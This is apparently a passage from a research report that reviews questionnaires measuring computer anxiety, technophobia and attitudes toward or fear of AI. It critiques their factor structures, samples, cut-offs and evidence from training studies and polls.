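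Wilson, Huggins-Manley and colleagues present a shorter, more general scale in *Development of the Abbreviated Technology Anxiety Scale (ATAS)*. They had expert panels review the items, collected data in three rounds, and arrived at an 11-item scale with total scores from 11 to 55. They recommend it only for "low-stakes purposes" in research and evaluation, a more modest claim than is made for many scales. Their definition of technology anxiety includes its "leading to the avoidance" of technology, which is a problem because many anxious people have to use computers at work.

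The scale is only a few years old, but its factor structure already varies from place to place. Wilson and colleagues found a single factor. *Psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version of the abbreviated technology anxiety scale* reports that their model had a CFI of 0.970, which is good, and an RMSEA of 0.100, which most researchers would call poor. *Validity and Reliability of the Abbreviated Technology Anxiety Scale in Turkish* (Mansuroğlu and Tek Sevindik, 2025) found two factors among 274 nursing students. *Psychometric Properties of the Persian Version of Abbreviated Technology Anxiety Scale*, a study of 1,158 students, also treats the scale as having two dimensions. Comparing average scores between these countries would therefore be unwise.

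### Keeping old items or replacing them

The best argument for keeping old items is that they can reveal changes nobody expected. In 1999, Ione DeOllos and David Morris, two sociologists at Ball State University, asked people aged 60 and over questions that Morris had asked a decade earlier. The share who said they would never learn to use a personal computer fell from 66.3 to 39.4 percent, according to The EDU Ledger's *study says older adults less negative about personal computers*. But Diverse Education's account of the same study (2005) reports that the share who agreed that computers isolate people by preventing normal social contact rose from 26.6 to 50.6 percent. These changes would have partly cancelled out in a total score. Only 94 people answered in 1999, which gives a margin of error of about ten points either way for a random sample, but both changes are much larger.

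By 1999, many computers had email and the web, which made them different from the computers of 1989. This is a serious problem for a scale meant to measure a lasting tendency in a person, because a change in the computers looks like a change in the person. It hardly matters in studies of public attitudes, where researchers want to know what people think of computers as they are.

Computer anxiety researchers rarely followed anything over time, which also weakens the argument for keeping old items. Powell counted only five longitudinal studies among the 276 articles she reviewed. Most researchers kept the old scales, outdated items included, without using them to measure a trend. Many also changed a few words, which made their totals harder to compare with earlier ones.

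Researchers who want a trend can avoid most of the conflict by keeping the plain statements of feeling word for word, replacing the items about devices and skills, and giving both versions to the same people at least once. Steelman and Tislar's data allow that comparison between the old scale and the new one. The correlation was only 0.50, so a researcher could not confidently convert a score on one into a score on the other, and a study that switched between them would have to start its trend again.

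## Studies that built scales for fear of AI

Wang and Wang built a new questionnaire to measure fear of AI, rather than replacing "computer" with "AI" in an old one, because they thought the existing questionnaires were of limited use for AI. Schepman and Rodway point out in *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* that questionnaires about accepting technology usually assume that people choose whether to use it. However, companies and governments often adopt AI without consulting the people it affects. An AI system can turn down someone's loan application even if that person refuses to use chatbots. Computer anxiety, defined as fear of using computers, doesn't include worry about such decisions.

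Schepman and Rodway wrote a set of statements about AI and gave them to 99 British workers, along with an older questionnaire on technology in general. Two of the questionnaire's four parts concern a person's own dealings with technology, such as keeping up with new products, and the other two concern technology in society. When the researchers entered all four parts into one analysis, only the two about society helped predict attitudes to AI.

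Liang and Lee published a short measure of fear of robots and AI in 2017, before Wang and Wang presented their scale as the first for AI anxiety. They took four items from a national survey that asked Americans how afraid they were of many things, and found that roughly a quarter had a heightened fear of robots and AI. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, object that two items are about robots and two about AI, and that one covers AI in general while another covers only jobs. They also cite a British survey in which a quarter of people confused AI with robots. These criticisms of the items are fair, but Liang and Lee had a random national sample, which hardly any later developer of an AI scale has had.

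### Wang and Wang's anxiety scale

Wang and Wang gave their questionnaire to 301 people. *Psychometric validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (Alshaibani, Al-Rahmi and Tawafak, 2025) quotes their definition of AI anxiety as a response of "anxiety or fear that inhibits an individual from interacting with AI". Like Wilson and colleagues' definition of technology anxiety, this leaves out people whose fear doesn't stop them from using the technology, such as a translator who uses AI every day but fears it will end her career.

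Of the 21 items, eight are about learning to use AI, six are mostly about job replacement, four come under "sociotechnical blindness", and three, about humanoid machines, come under "AI configuration". *The Roles of Personality Traits, AI Anxiety, and Demographic Factors* (2022) reports an alpha of 0.97 for the learning items, which means the average correlation between the eight items was about 0.8. People were answering almost the same question eight times, so the high alpha is little evidence of how well the items cover the fear of learning.

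"Sociotechnical blindness" is an odd name for a fear. It refers to anxiety that comes from not understanding how much AI depends on humans. Yet one item is about fear that someone will misuse AI, and a person with that fear is thinking about humans. The name implies that respondents have misunderstood something, which can't be inferred from their answers. Sanvitale's complaint that the computer scales treated criticism as a personal failing applies here too.

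The total score mixes fear of learning to use AI with fear of what AI will do to people. Someone who is completely at ease with AI tools but very worried about everything else might rate the eight learning items at 1 and the other 13 items at 6. Their total would be 8 + 78 = 86, close to the neutral total of 84, so they would seem to have no particular feelings about AI.

The four parts also relate differently to other opinions about AI. *The Roles of Personality Traits, AI Anxiety, and Demographic Factors* surveyed 350 people in Turkey using both Wang and Wang's scale and Schepman and Rodway's. Those who were more anxious about learning to use AI saw fewer benefits in it and were less forgiving of its drawbacks. Fear of humanoid machines was the strongest predictor of how forgiving people were, with a standardised coefficient of −0.38. Anxiety about jobs and sociotechnical blindness predicted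 neither attitude once the analysis included the other parts. Three quarters of the participants were women and their average age was 24, so the pattern may not hold for older workers, who may have more to lose.

### Scoring positive and negative views separately

Schepman and Rodway wrote 32 statements about AI, half favourable and half unfavourable. In May 2019 they recruited 100 workers through Prolific, a British website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded one man who got all 11 attention checks wrong, including one that asked whether a chair is an animal.

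They then removed seven statements that hardly correlated with the others and five that did not belong clearly to one factor. The remaining 20 make up the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, with 12 positive items (alpha 0.88) and eight negative ones (alpha 0.83). Both alphas correspond to an average correlation of about 0.38 between items in the same subscale, so these items overlap much less than Wang and Wang's learning items do.

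The removed statements included the three most common worries. Of the 99 workers, 75 agreed that AI threatens people's job security, 67 were concerned about AI mining their personal data, and 67 wanted to ban AI from life-or-death decisions. The statement that AI is sinister stayed, although only 21 agreed with it. Factor analysis keeps statements that separate people in the same way as the other statements do, and a worry that enthusiasts and sceptics share doesn't separate them. Removing such worries is reasonable if the aim is to rank people by their attitude, but it makes the average score a poor guide to how worried the public is.

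Schepman and Rodway tested the 20 items and concluded that they could not be combined into one score. A single dimension accounted for 48 percent of the variation the items shared, well below the usual requirement of 85 percent. *Sociodemographic factors, anxiety and attitudes toward generative artificial intelligence among nurses* reports the two subscales separately, as Schepman and Rodway advised, but *AI literacy and attitudes among maternal and child health nurses* combines all the items into a total from 20 to 100.

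Krägeloh (2025) and three co-authors also ended up with two scores, but they started from a much larger pool of 96 statements. They had reworded 44 of these from robot questionnaires, partly with ChatGPT's help, and added 52 about matters specific to AI. In January 2024 they put all of them to 604 American adults and chose among them with a method called Rasch analysis. For a statement that people either accept or reject, the Rasch model is

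P(agree) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

where θ is the strength of a person's attitude and b is how strong an attitude has to be before that person is as likely to agree as not. A version for five-point ratings works on the same principle. The researcher removes the statements whose answers depart furthest from the model and runs it again.

When the team analysed all 96 statements together, with the ratings of the negative ones reversed, the method left only 14 statements, all positive. So they analysed the positive and negative statements separately and kept eight of each. They also dropped three statements because of their meaning. One, that AI can create new forms of interaction, seemed to be a fact rather than an attitude. The other two were that something bad might happen if people depended on AI too much, and it is hard to disagree that too much of something is bad. The resulting Artificial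 Intelligence Attitudes Inventory has alphas of 0.93 for its positive half and 0.91 for its negative half.

Americans in this sample with more education saw more benefits in AI but were just as concerned about it as everyone else. The average positive score was 20.5 for those with a high school education or less and 26.1 for those with postgraduate degrees, while negative scores did not differ by education. A single combined score would have shown only that more educated people liked AI more.

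It is less clear how separate positive and negative views are. The Inventory's two halves correlated at −0.29, but the two factors in Schepman and Rodway's scale correlated at 0.59 after reverse scoring, a much closer link. Krägeloh mentions a study in India that used a robot questionnaire and found a slight positive correlation between positive and negative attitudes. The answer options may explain part of this. The Inventory's run from "not agree at all" to "completely agree", so anyone who tends to tick high numbers scores high on both halves, which weakens a negative correlation.

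Some developers still prefer a single score. The 12-item scale from which Gnambs et al. took their nine items gives one, and *Measuring Public Opinion Towards Artificial Intelligence* proposes a six-item scale with one dimension because earlier scales were too long, not consistent enough or only negative. A short scale with a single score is convenient in a survey about something else, but in a study of fear, a middling score could come from someone with no opinion or from someone with strong hopes and strong fears.

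### Attitudes and distress

Krägeloh's team also asked the 604 Americans about depression, anxiety and stress in the past week, to check that the scale measured attitudes rather than distress. The negative half of the scale correlated at 0.12 with general anxiety. Surprisingly, the positive half correlated at 0.29, so people with more anxiety were, if anything, more enthusiastic about AI.

Age accounts for some of the difference, because younger people were both more anxious and more favourable to AI. Adjusting the published correlations for age with the usual partial correlation formula gives about 0.24 for the positive half and 0.21 for the negative half, so general anxiety is then about equally correlated with hopes and concerns. The team suggest that distressed people may pay closer attention to both the promise and the risks of AI. A habit of ticking high numbers would produce the same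 pattern, because high answers also raise the distress score.

The weak correlations are good evidence that concern about AI is not just a symptom of being an anxious person. The Inventory could still be measuring fear of AI in particular, though. Six of its eight negative items begin with "I am concerned", "I am worried" or "I am afraid", and an otherwise calm person could mean those words literally.

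### Threats by function and setting

The Threats of Artificial Intelligence scale by Kieslich and colleagues measures what this report calls risk perception. They chose not to measure fear directly because they see it as following from a judgement. A person applying for credit is unlikely to be afraid of the computer itself, but she may become afraid if she judges that it could harm her and that she can do little about it.

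The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale divides what AI does into four functions: recognising something, predicting how it will develop, recommending an action and deciding on one. Each function has three statements with blanks, which researchers fill in for the setting they are studying. In autumn 2019, 891 members of a German online panel were assigned at random to loans, hiring or medical treatment, and rated the 12 statements for that setting from 1 (non-threatening) to 5 (very threatening). The table gives the average rating of the three statements for each function.

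| What the AI does | Loans | Hiring | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Predicts | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Recommends | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Decides | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

People were fairly relaxed about an AI that recommends a medical treatment and much less relaxed about one that chooses it. A single question about "AI in medicine" would have hidden this difference. Kieslich and colleagues also tested whether the scale worked the same way in all three settings. It did, apart from one item, so they could compare average scores between settings. Few developers of computer anxiety scales had run this test.

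One weakness is that the statements don't specify who is threatened. The researchers wanted to know how threatened people felt themselves, but they asked how threatening the applications are. A tenured civil servant might rate hiring software as very threatening because it could hurt other people.

The participants also rated how afraid, frightened and anxious they felt about AI in their setting. Each of the four functions had what the researchers call a small effect on fear, with standardised coefficients between about 0.13 and 0.20. Taken together, the effect is larger than that suggests. If four measures each have a coefficient β and correlate with one another at ρ, the share of the variation in fear that they jointly explain is

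4β² + 12ρβ²

The study found that the four were highly correlated. With β = 0.17 for each and an illustrative correlation of ρ = 0.6 between each pair, they would together explain about a third of the variation in fear. So people who saw more threat tended to report more fear, but many saw a threat without being particularly afraid.

In *Validity and reliability of the Chinese version of Threats of Artificial Intelligence*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that their 2,137 Chinese participants answered as if all 12 statements in a setting measured one thing, rather than four functions of AI. The researchers suggest that people in China think more holistically, or that AI was too new there for people to distinguish its functions. Many participants may also have stopped reading closely, since they rated all three versions, a total of 36 very similar statements, for 1.7 yuan. The Germans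 rated only 12. The one-factor model did not fit well, with an RMSEA of about 0.12, above the researchers' own limit of 0.08.

Cai and colleagues reported correlations of 0.14 to 0.19 between perceived threat and general anxiety, which they took as evidence that the scale was valid. Krägeloh's team interpreted correlations of about the same size between negative attitudes and distress as evidence that their scale measured something other than anxiety.

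### One name for several scales

At least three questionnaires now share the abbreviation AIAS. Wang and Wang's scale and the scale for academic writing that Alshaibani and colleagues published in 2025 are both called the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale. The third is the four-item AI Attitude Scale from 2023 (AIAS-4), on which a high score means that a person likes AI. A rise in "AIAS scores" could therefore mean that people had become more afraid of AI or less.

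Alshaibani and colleagues asked academics and graduate students what worried them about using AI in research papers and turned the replies into 20 statements. They then had 219 people at one Saudi university, 85 percent of them graduate students, rate the statements. Anyone who had never used AI tools for academic work could not take part, which probably excluded some of the most anxious people. The four factors were doubts about accuracy, fear of committing plagiarism, a lack of guidelines and fear of losing research skills. These have little in common with Wang and Wang's factors. Some of the statements are not about anxiety. One is a factual claim that official guidance on using AI for research is missing, so someone who calmly agrees with it gets a higher anxiety score. The published results also list one statement twice, with different loadings.

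| Scale | Using or learning to use AI | What AI may do to people |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang's anxiety scale | Eight items on learning | Jobs, dependence, misuse, humanoid machines |
| General Attitudes scale | Wanting to use AI counts as positive | Spying, errors, control over people |
| Threats scale | None | Judging people and deciding about them |
| Attitudes Inventory | Interest in learning counts as positive | Privacy, manipulation, less human contact |
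| Academic writing scale | Accuracy, plagiarism, guidelines, lost skills | The future of research |

Studies that use Wang and Wang's scale do not all use the same version. In *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, nursing students rated the items on five points instead of seven, and the AI configuration factor was changed to cover worry about systems that fail, with four items instead of three. A total of 84 is neutral on the seven-point version, but on the five-point version it is the score for agreeing with every statement. The Turkish translation used in *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* has 16 items. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* puts a statement about becoming dependent on AI under sociotechnical blindness instead of job replacement, where Wang and Wang had it. *Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and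 future career concerns*, a study of Jordanian students, attributes a different set of four factors to Wang and Wang, including "performance anxiety" and "societal impact anxiety".

Other researchers have divided AI anxiety more finely. *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety based on the integrated fear acquisition theory* finds eight factors in 494 questionnaires. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, combined existing measures into nine dimensions, including technophobia and "technoparanoia", and described the evidence on the structure of AI anxiety as fragmented. Average scores from these studies can't usefully be compared with one another.

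### Samples, retests and behaviour

The samples are better than those of the 1980s in that fewer consist only of students. Krägeloh's team surveyed people aged 18 to 89, more than half of whom had no education beyond high school. But nearly all the developers recruited online, from people who had signed up or were willing to answer questionnaires. People who avoid new technology are unlikely to be among them, so the samples could understate fear of using AI in particular. Participants were also often well educated. In the German panel, 82 percent had the highest school-leaving certificate.

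Retests remain rare. *Psychometric Properties of the General Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Sadri Damirchi, Abbasi and colleagues, 2025) reports retest correlations of 0.69 and 0.74 for an Iranian translation of Schepman and Rodway's scale. Retests of the Computer Anxiety Index gave somewhat higher figures, so attitudes to AI may be a little less settled than fear of computers was, though one translation is limited evidence. Krägeloh's team acknowledges that it did no retest.

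Checks against behaviour are even scarcer. Schepman and Rodway collected 42 news stories about AI applications and asked people how comfortable they were with each application. People were at ease with AI that helps to detect life on other planets, and least comfortable with AI that listens to conversations to predict relationship breakdowns. Those who were more comfortable with the applications also scored higher on the scale. This is a sensible check for a scale of general attitudes because it ties an abstract opinion to particular cases. Scores on the ATAI, a five-item scale described in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*, similarly predict people's willingness to use AI products. Its three fear items have an alpha of only 0.66, which is unsurprising because they range from losing jobs to the destruction of humankind.

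These checks all compare one questionnaire with another. Glass and Knight, by contrast, timed students at an Apple II in 1988. The closest equivalent for AI is *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, in which people judged whether faces were real or synthetic, with guidance available, and also filled in the General Attitudes scale. More studies of this kind would show whether people who score as negative about AI rely on it less.

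Reviewers have begun to examine the scales as a group. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Attitude Measurement Instruments in Healthcare*, found enough questionnaires in that field alone to review systematically how well they measure attitudes toward AI.

### Items older than ChatGPT

Schepman and Rodway's participants in 2019 read that AI meant "devices that can perform tasks that would usually require human intelligence", such as computers or robots. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many people probably think first of a chatbot when they hear "AI". The definition still covers chatbots, but several of the scale's items mean something different to someone who uses one.

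The clearest case is the item "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors". In 2019 the most common answer was neutral, from 39 of the 99 workers, presumably because they didn't know. Someone who has since caught a chatbot inventing a reference can agree from experience without disliking AI, but agreement still counts as a negative attitude. "I would like to use Artificial Intelligence in my own job" now has the same problem as the 1985 item about buying a home computer, because many people already use AI at work.

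Wang and Wang's learning items include one about reading a manual, but few people have read a manual for a chatbot. Their items on humanoid machines are now ambiguous because a chatbot can sound human without having a body. The job items have probably aged best, because the situations they describe were speculative for most office workers in 2019 and are easier to picture now.

Researchers can adapt the Threats scale to any new setting by filling in its blanks, which is an advantage over a fixed list of items. But the four functions of AI it covers (recognising, predicting, recommending and deciding) are fixed, and Kieslich and colleagues counted generating things as part of deciding. An AI that writes a student's essay or fakes a politician's voice is not deciding anything, and it doesn't fit well under the other three functions either.

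The Attitudes Inventory is newer and has items on misinformation and cyber-attacks, which suit current AI systems. It also kept the item "Something bad might happen if AI developed into living beings", which comes from a 2006 robot questionnaire.

The best evidence on whether these scales go out of date is Schepman and Rodway (2026), *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*. They chose ten of their items using three samples of about 300 people from 2021 and 2022, most or all of whom answered before ChatGPT's release. In 2024 they gave these items to a new, representative sample of 500 British adults. The items again formed a positive and a negative factor, and the scores predicted how comfortable people were with seven kinds of AI application. Comparing average scores from before and after ChatGPT would also require a test of scalar invariance between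 the earlier samples and the 2024 one.

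## Surveys and training studies on experience and anxiety

Charles Rubin told magazine readers in 1983 that computerphobia was a natural reaction to something unfamiliar, which implied that it would wear off with use. Researchers could test this by comparing people who had a lot of computer experience with people who had almost none, or by measuring the same people before and after they gained experience. Most compared different people because that takes only one questionnaire, but it gives much weaker evidence about whether using a computer reduces fear.

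### What the reviews found

In 1990 Larry Rosen, who ran the Computerphobia Reduction Program, and Maguire published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 81 research reports. They concluded that the reports did not support six common beliefs about computerphobic people, and that experience alone was not a cure. In their 1987 studies, Rosen, Sears and Weil had also found that experience of using computers neither reduced students' anxiety nor improved their attitudes. Rosen had some interest in this conclusion, because a treatment programme would have little purpose if ordinary practice worked just as well.

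Later reviews seem to give more support to a link between experience and lower anxiety. Hogan, in *Technophobia Amongst Older Adults in Ireland*, counts the 1999 meta-analysis by Chua, Chen and Wong among the work suggesting that more experienced people are less anxious. Powell found 89 articles on experience, more than on any other topic, and in about 80 percent of them people with more experience were less anxious. The pattern was similar in the 1990s and the 2000s, and among students and working adults.

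The two conclusions are compatible. Powell's 80 percent figure describes a difference between people, and 71 percent of the studies of experience relied on a single survey. Rosen and Maguire asked whether experience changes a person.

### Why experienced people may be calmer

Using a computer may make people less anxious, but people who are already calm may also use computers more. Suppose 50 of 100 students are anxious, and 20 of them use a computer regularly, compared with 40 of the 50 calm students. Then a third of the regular users are anxious (20 of 60), compared with three quarters of the other students (30 of 40). The correlation between use and anxiety is about −0.41, even if use has no effect on anxiety. A meta-analysis of dozens of such surveys estimates the correlation more precisely but doesn't show what caused it.

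Avoidance may be part of the explanation. Hogan reports that Chua and her co-authors concluded that computer anxiety leads people to avoid computers. Avoidance could also widen a small difference. In a 2006 study that Powell summarises, students with low anxiety gained more confidence from computer training than students with high anxiety. Someone who starts out nervous may therefore practise less and gain less from the practice.

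Hogan's own survey separates two things that experience might change. She gave questionnaires to 160 members of retirement associations in the west of Ireland, about half of whom used computers. One questionnaire asked how anxious various situations involving computers would make them. Another asked which thoughts, favourable or self-critical, they had when using a computer or imagining it. The differences between users and non-users were very uneven:

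| Share with moderate or high technophobia | Computer users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety questionnaire | 29 percent | 33 percent |
| Thoughts questionnaire | 11 percent | 43 percent |

Hogan concluded that experience alone is not enough to reduce computer anxiety. The four-point gap in anxiety was not statistically significant, but with about 70 people in each group the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so users could have been considerably less anxious than non-users, or somewhat more. The result for thoughts is much clearer, but like other surveys it cannot separate cause from effect, because people who expect to make fools of themselves may never start using computers. The participants were also not typical older people. The associations ran computer courses, and a British survey from about the same time found that only 22 percent of older adults had used a computer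 in the previous year.

Differences in experience may explain some of the difference in computer anxiety between men and women. Powell reviewed 80 articles on gender, of which 40 found women more anxious, 35 found no difference and five found men more anxious. The results depended partly on who took part. Nearly all the studies of children found girls more anxious, while about two thirds of the studies of college students found no difference. Powell suggests that women at college may have had more contact with computers than women in general. In one 1995 study, the gap between men and women disappeared once the researcher took experience into account.

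Experience does not fully explain the gap between men and women, though. A study of British students between 1992 and 1998, when computers were spreading fast, found that the gap widened because anxiety fell among men and stayed the same among women. Another team compared students in 1986 and 2005 and found a gap only in 1986. The five studies in which men were more anxious included men in Hong Kong and Taiwan, men training to teach in elementary schools, and unemployed adults. These results would be hard to explain if women had a fixed tendency to fear computers.

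Findings on age are similarly mixed. Powell found 16 articles in which older people were more anxious and 16 in which age made no difference. Among working adults, age was unrelated to anxiety in the 1990s but related to it in the 2000s. Her explanation is that few adults of any age had encountered computers at school by the 1990s, but younger adults had by the 2000s.

On that reasoning, anxiety should die out as new generations grow up with computers. Bozionelos tested this in 2001 by comparing groups of different ages and found that the youngest was the most anxious. He also found that people with more experience were less anxious. The groups differed in education as well as age, and Powell records that the graduate students were less anxious than the undergraduates. Still, the age result is good evidence against the assumption that a generation will be at ease with a technology just because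 they grew up with it.

### Courses and treatment programmes

Studies of training are better evidence than surveys because most of them measured people more than once. More than half of the 41 articles on training in Powell's review used tests before and after. Students in a compulsory course can't easily avoid the computer, so a fall in anxiety during the course can't be explained simply by calm people choosing to use it. Most of the studies found that training reduced anxiety. Just over a tenth found no relationship, and all of those dated from the 1990s.

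A class's average anxiety score can fall because anxious students withdraw. If 30 students score 50 on an anxiety scale and ten score 70, the average is 55. If eight of the ten anxious students then leave, the average falls to about 51, although nobody's score has changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only the students who filled in the questionnaire both times, but then they learn nothing about those who left because they found the course unbearable.

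The type of experience also seems to matter. Powell cites studies in which people who remembered a relaxed first encounter with a computer were less anxious, although anxious people may remember their first encounter as worse than it was. Classes that met more often and lasted longer brought a greater change in anxiety. In another study, people were less anxious when the course was labelled an "opportunity".

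*Treating technophobia* (Rosen, Sears and Weil, 1993) reports the most elaborate attempt to treat computer anxiety, a five-week programme that offered two kinds of individual treatment and one group treatment. The 162 students who started treatment were taking a course that required them to use a computer. Treated students became less anxious, had fewer negative thoughts about computers and held more favourable attitudes. They also got better grades in their computer courses and were less likely to drop out. They changed more in five weeks than similar students did in various ten-week courses that used computers.

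That comparison is the best evidence that something other than practice was at work, since both groups were using computers. Part of the improvement would have happened anyway, because people who score unusually high on a questionnaire tend to score closer to the average next time. The expected size of this effect is

expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

where r is the retest correlation. For the Computer Anxiety Index, Broek found an r of 0.82 over a semester in a programming class. At that value, a group chosen for scoring 15 points above average would score about 12 points above it the second time, a fall of nearly three points without any treatment. A fall that small could hardly be the whole of what Rosen and colleagues described as dramatic.

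Selection is a more serious problem, because students decided for themselves whether to start and finish the programme. Those who dropped out were more anxious and more negative than those who stayed or never began. The results therefore describe people willing to be treated. Six months later the researchers examined 41 students, a quarter of those who had started, and found that the gains had lasted. About half of the 41 would now consider a career involving computers. Students who had gone back to avoiding computers may have been less likely to come to the follow-up.

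All three treatments worked equally well. Each may have been effective in its own way, or they may have worked because of something they shared, such as regular attention from someone sympathetic. The comparison with ordinary courses can't distinguish between these explanations, because students in those courses received neither the treatments nor the attention.

Changing the teaching in an ordinary class had less effect. *A Study of Anxiety Reducing Teaching Methods and Computer Anxiety* (Taylor, 1992) compared two groups of students in an introductory course at a Texas community college, one with teaching designed to reduce anxiety and the other with traditional teaching. The groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, measured by the Computer Anxiety Index, or in learning, measured by a test of computer literacy. In a 1990 training experiment by Harrington and two colleagues, some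 students learned by computer and others from a lecture. Learning by computer did not reduce anxiety, and it worked less well for anxious students than for calm ones.

Taylor's students chose their own classes, so the groups may have differed from the start. A useful method might also seem to do nothing in a class like his because most people who filled in the Index scored well on the calm side of neutral. If one student in ten was very anxious and the new teaching lowered that student's score by 20 points, the class average would fall by only two points. A researcher comparing a few classes would probably miss this. Rosen's programme, by contrast, worked directly with students who needed help. The two studies are compatible if treatment helps a minority and most students have little anxiety to begin with.

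### How many people were technophobic

The size of that minority depends on where researchers set the cut-off. Published estimates range from a few percent of a group to all of it.

Rosen and his colleagues later revised their three questionnaires on anxiety, thoughts and attitudes. Each has 20 items and a total score between 20 and 100, which is classed as no technophobia, low technophobia, or moderate or high technophobia. *Measuring the technophobia among middle-aged and older adults in Latvia* (Zarina, Circenis and Erts, 2018) gives the range for low technophobia on the anxiety questionnaire as 42 to 49, so a score of 50 or more must count as moderate or high. Answers are scored from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"), with 2 for "a little" and 3 for "a fair amount". A person who would feel a little anxious in ten of the situations and a fair amount in the other ten scores 50 and falls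 in the top category, though few people would call that a phobia.

Combining questionnaires raises the figure further. Hogan reports these shares of moderate or high technophobia among people over 65:

| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety questionnaire | 36 percent | 17 percent |
| Thoughts questionnaire | 26 percent | 22 percent |
| Both combined | 52 percent | 36 percent |

The share of older women with a serious problem was therefore 26, 36 or 52 percent, depending on whether it was based on one questionnaire, the other, or the two combined. The combined figures are almost exactly what one would get by counting everybody with a bad score on either questionnaire, if the two scores were unrelated. That calculation gives 53 percent for women, or 1 − (0.64 × 0.74), and 35 percent for men. The Computerphobia Reduction Program's original any-one-of-three rule raised the share in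 the same way.

Men and women did not differ significantly on either questionnaire alone, but they did on the combined measure. Yet about the same share of both groups used computers. If the combined score measured a fear that keeps people away from computers, a smaller share of women than men should have used them.

The best-known prevalence figures come from Weil and Rosen, who surveyed about 3,400 first-year students at 38 universities in 23 countries between 1992 and 1994. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Widespread Consumer Fear of New Technology Found*, about 30 percent of the American students and all of the Indonesians were technophobic. The figure for Japan was 58 percent. A figure of 29 percent for all the countries also circulates, but it is probably the American figure. An average of 29 percent is very unlikely, because only five of the 23 countries were below 30 percent and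 eight were above 50.

Japan already had plenty of technology in the early 1990s, so the high figure there is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear comes from unfamiliar machines. Japanese students may have had little contact with computers at school despite living among electronics. The questionnaire may also have worked differently in Japanese, but nobody can tell without a test of measurement invariance. The Indonesian result makes the second explanation more plausible, because the cut-off classed every student there as phobic, and it is more likely that the cut-off was wrong than that all of them were phobic.

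The attitude questionnaire was unreliable in both Ireland and Latvia. In Ireland its Cronbach's alpha was 0.28, which means that answers to its 20 items were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of about 0.02. Hogan left it out of her analysis and notes that Weil and Rosen had also found it unreliable outside the United States. In Latvia, Zarina and colleagues got 0.55, still poor for a scale of that length. Their anxiety questionnaire was much more reliable, at 0.95, but its results illustrate another problem with summary labels. The researchers described the level of technophobia as low because the 62 participants averaged about 46, although individual scores ran from 27 to 95.

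The word "phobia" doesn't fit estimates this high. *Technophobia* (Brosnan, 1998) gives a figure of up to half the population, counting people who were anxious about information technology or had negative opinions of it. Rosen told the newspaper that the worst form caused sweaty palms, heart palpitations and headaches. *An evaluation of two clinically-derived treatments for technophobia* (Brosnan and Thorpe, 2006) notes that researchers had found technophobia as severe as more traditional phobias. That may well be true of the people who need treatment, but it can't be true of half the population. Combining the severity of the worst cases with the prevalence of mild unease badly exaggerates the problem.

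### Predicting performance and later use

Even an arbitrary anxiety scale would be useful if its scores predicted what people do. Powell's review is the broadest test of this, and it found weak evidence for such prediction. About half of the 35 articles on performance found no relationship with anxiety. Most of the others found that anxious people did worse, for example in grades, reading tests or time taken on simple computer tasks.

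An even split between studies that find a relationship and studies that don't is roughly what one would expect if the relationship were real but small. If the true correlation between anxiety and performance were −0.2 everywhere, a study with 100 participants would have only about a 50 percent chance of finding a statistically significant result, so about half of such studies would report no relationship. Powell's average sample was 255, and at that size a correlation of about −0.12 would produce the same split. In either case, anxiety would account for between 1 and 4 percent of the variation in performance.

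Some studies found patterns that an average would hide. A 1994 study found that anxiety affected performance in an introductory course but not in an intermediate one, and that it made no difference among people with more experience. This supports the idea that anxiety matters most at the beginning. A 1998 review described the relationship between anxiety and performance as an inverted cup, in which people with very low or very high anxiety did worst. A correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, so it could be near zero even if this pattern were strong.

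A 2007 study that Powell lists found that performance improved for people whose anxiety fell from high to low and got worse for people whose high anxiety rose further. The study is more informative than a single survey because it compares the same people at different times. But the improvement in performance may have come first, since students who are doing well have reason to relax.

About 60 percent of 23 articles on intention to use computers found that anxious people were less willing to use them, and about 40 percent found no relationship. More than nine in ten of these studies asked the same people about their anxiety and their plans in a single survey. Intention is also a poor substitute for actual use. An employee may dread the new accounting system but use it every day because her job requires it. Powell points out that few researchers had looked at whether use was voluntary.

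She also found that studies in the 1990s tended to find that anxious people saw computers as less useful, while most studies in the 2000s found no relationship. There were too few studies to be sure of this change. In one study of an online learning system, the more anxious students rated it as more useful. By then many people probably knew they needed computers, whether or not they liked using them.

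The best evidence that anxiety scores predict behaviour comes from Rosen's programme, where the students who dropped out had the highest scores at the start. But dropping out of treatment for a fear is closely tied to the fear itself, so this doesn't show that the scores would predict something more distant, such as who will use a computer at work five years later. Testing that would have meant following people for years, which researchers rarely did. Nearly two thirds of the articles Powell reviewed used a single survey.

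### AI use and concern about AI

Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll found that Americans were using AI more but viewed it more negatively, the opposite of what would be expected if familiarity reduced fear.

The poll is weaker evidence against the idea that familiarity reduces worry than it first appears, because polling organisations normally interview different people each time. As an invented example, suppose that 40 percent of people who use AI and 60 percent of those who don't are worried about it. If the share of adults who use AI rose from 40 to 60 percent in a year, and new users became as relaxed as existing ones, the share of all adults who are worried would fall from 52 to 48 percent. If a poll found that it had risen to 58 percent instead, something else, such as news about job losses or AI-generated fakes, must have increased worry by more than use reduced it. Use could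 therefore reduce a person's worry even while worry rose across the country.

The real poll shows that growing use was not enough to make the public more favourable to AI, so the spread of the tools is not by itself a good reason to expect opposition to disappear as people get used to them.

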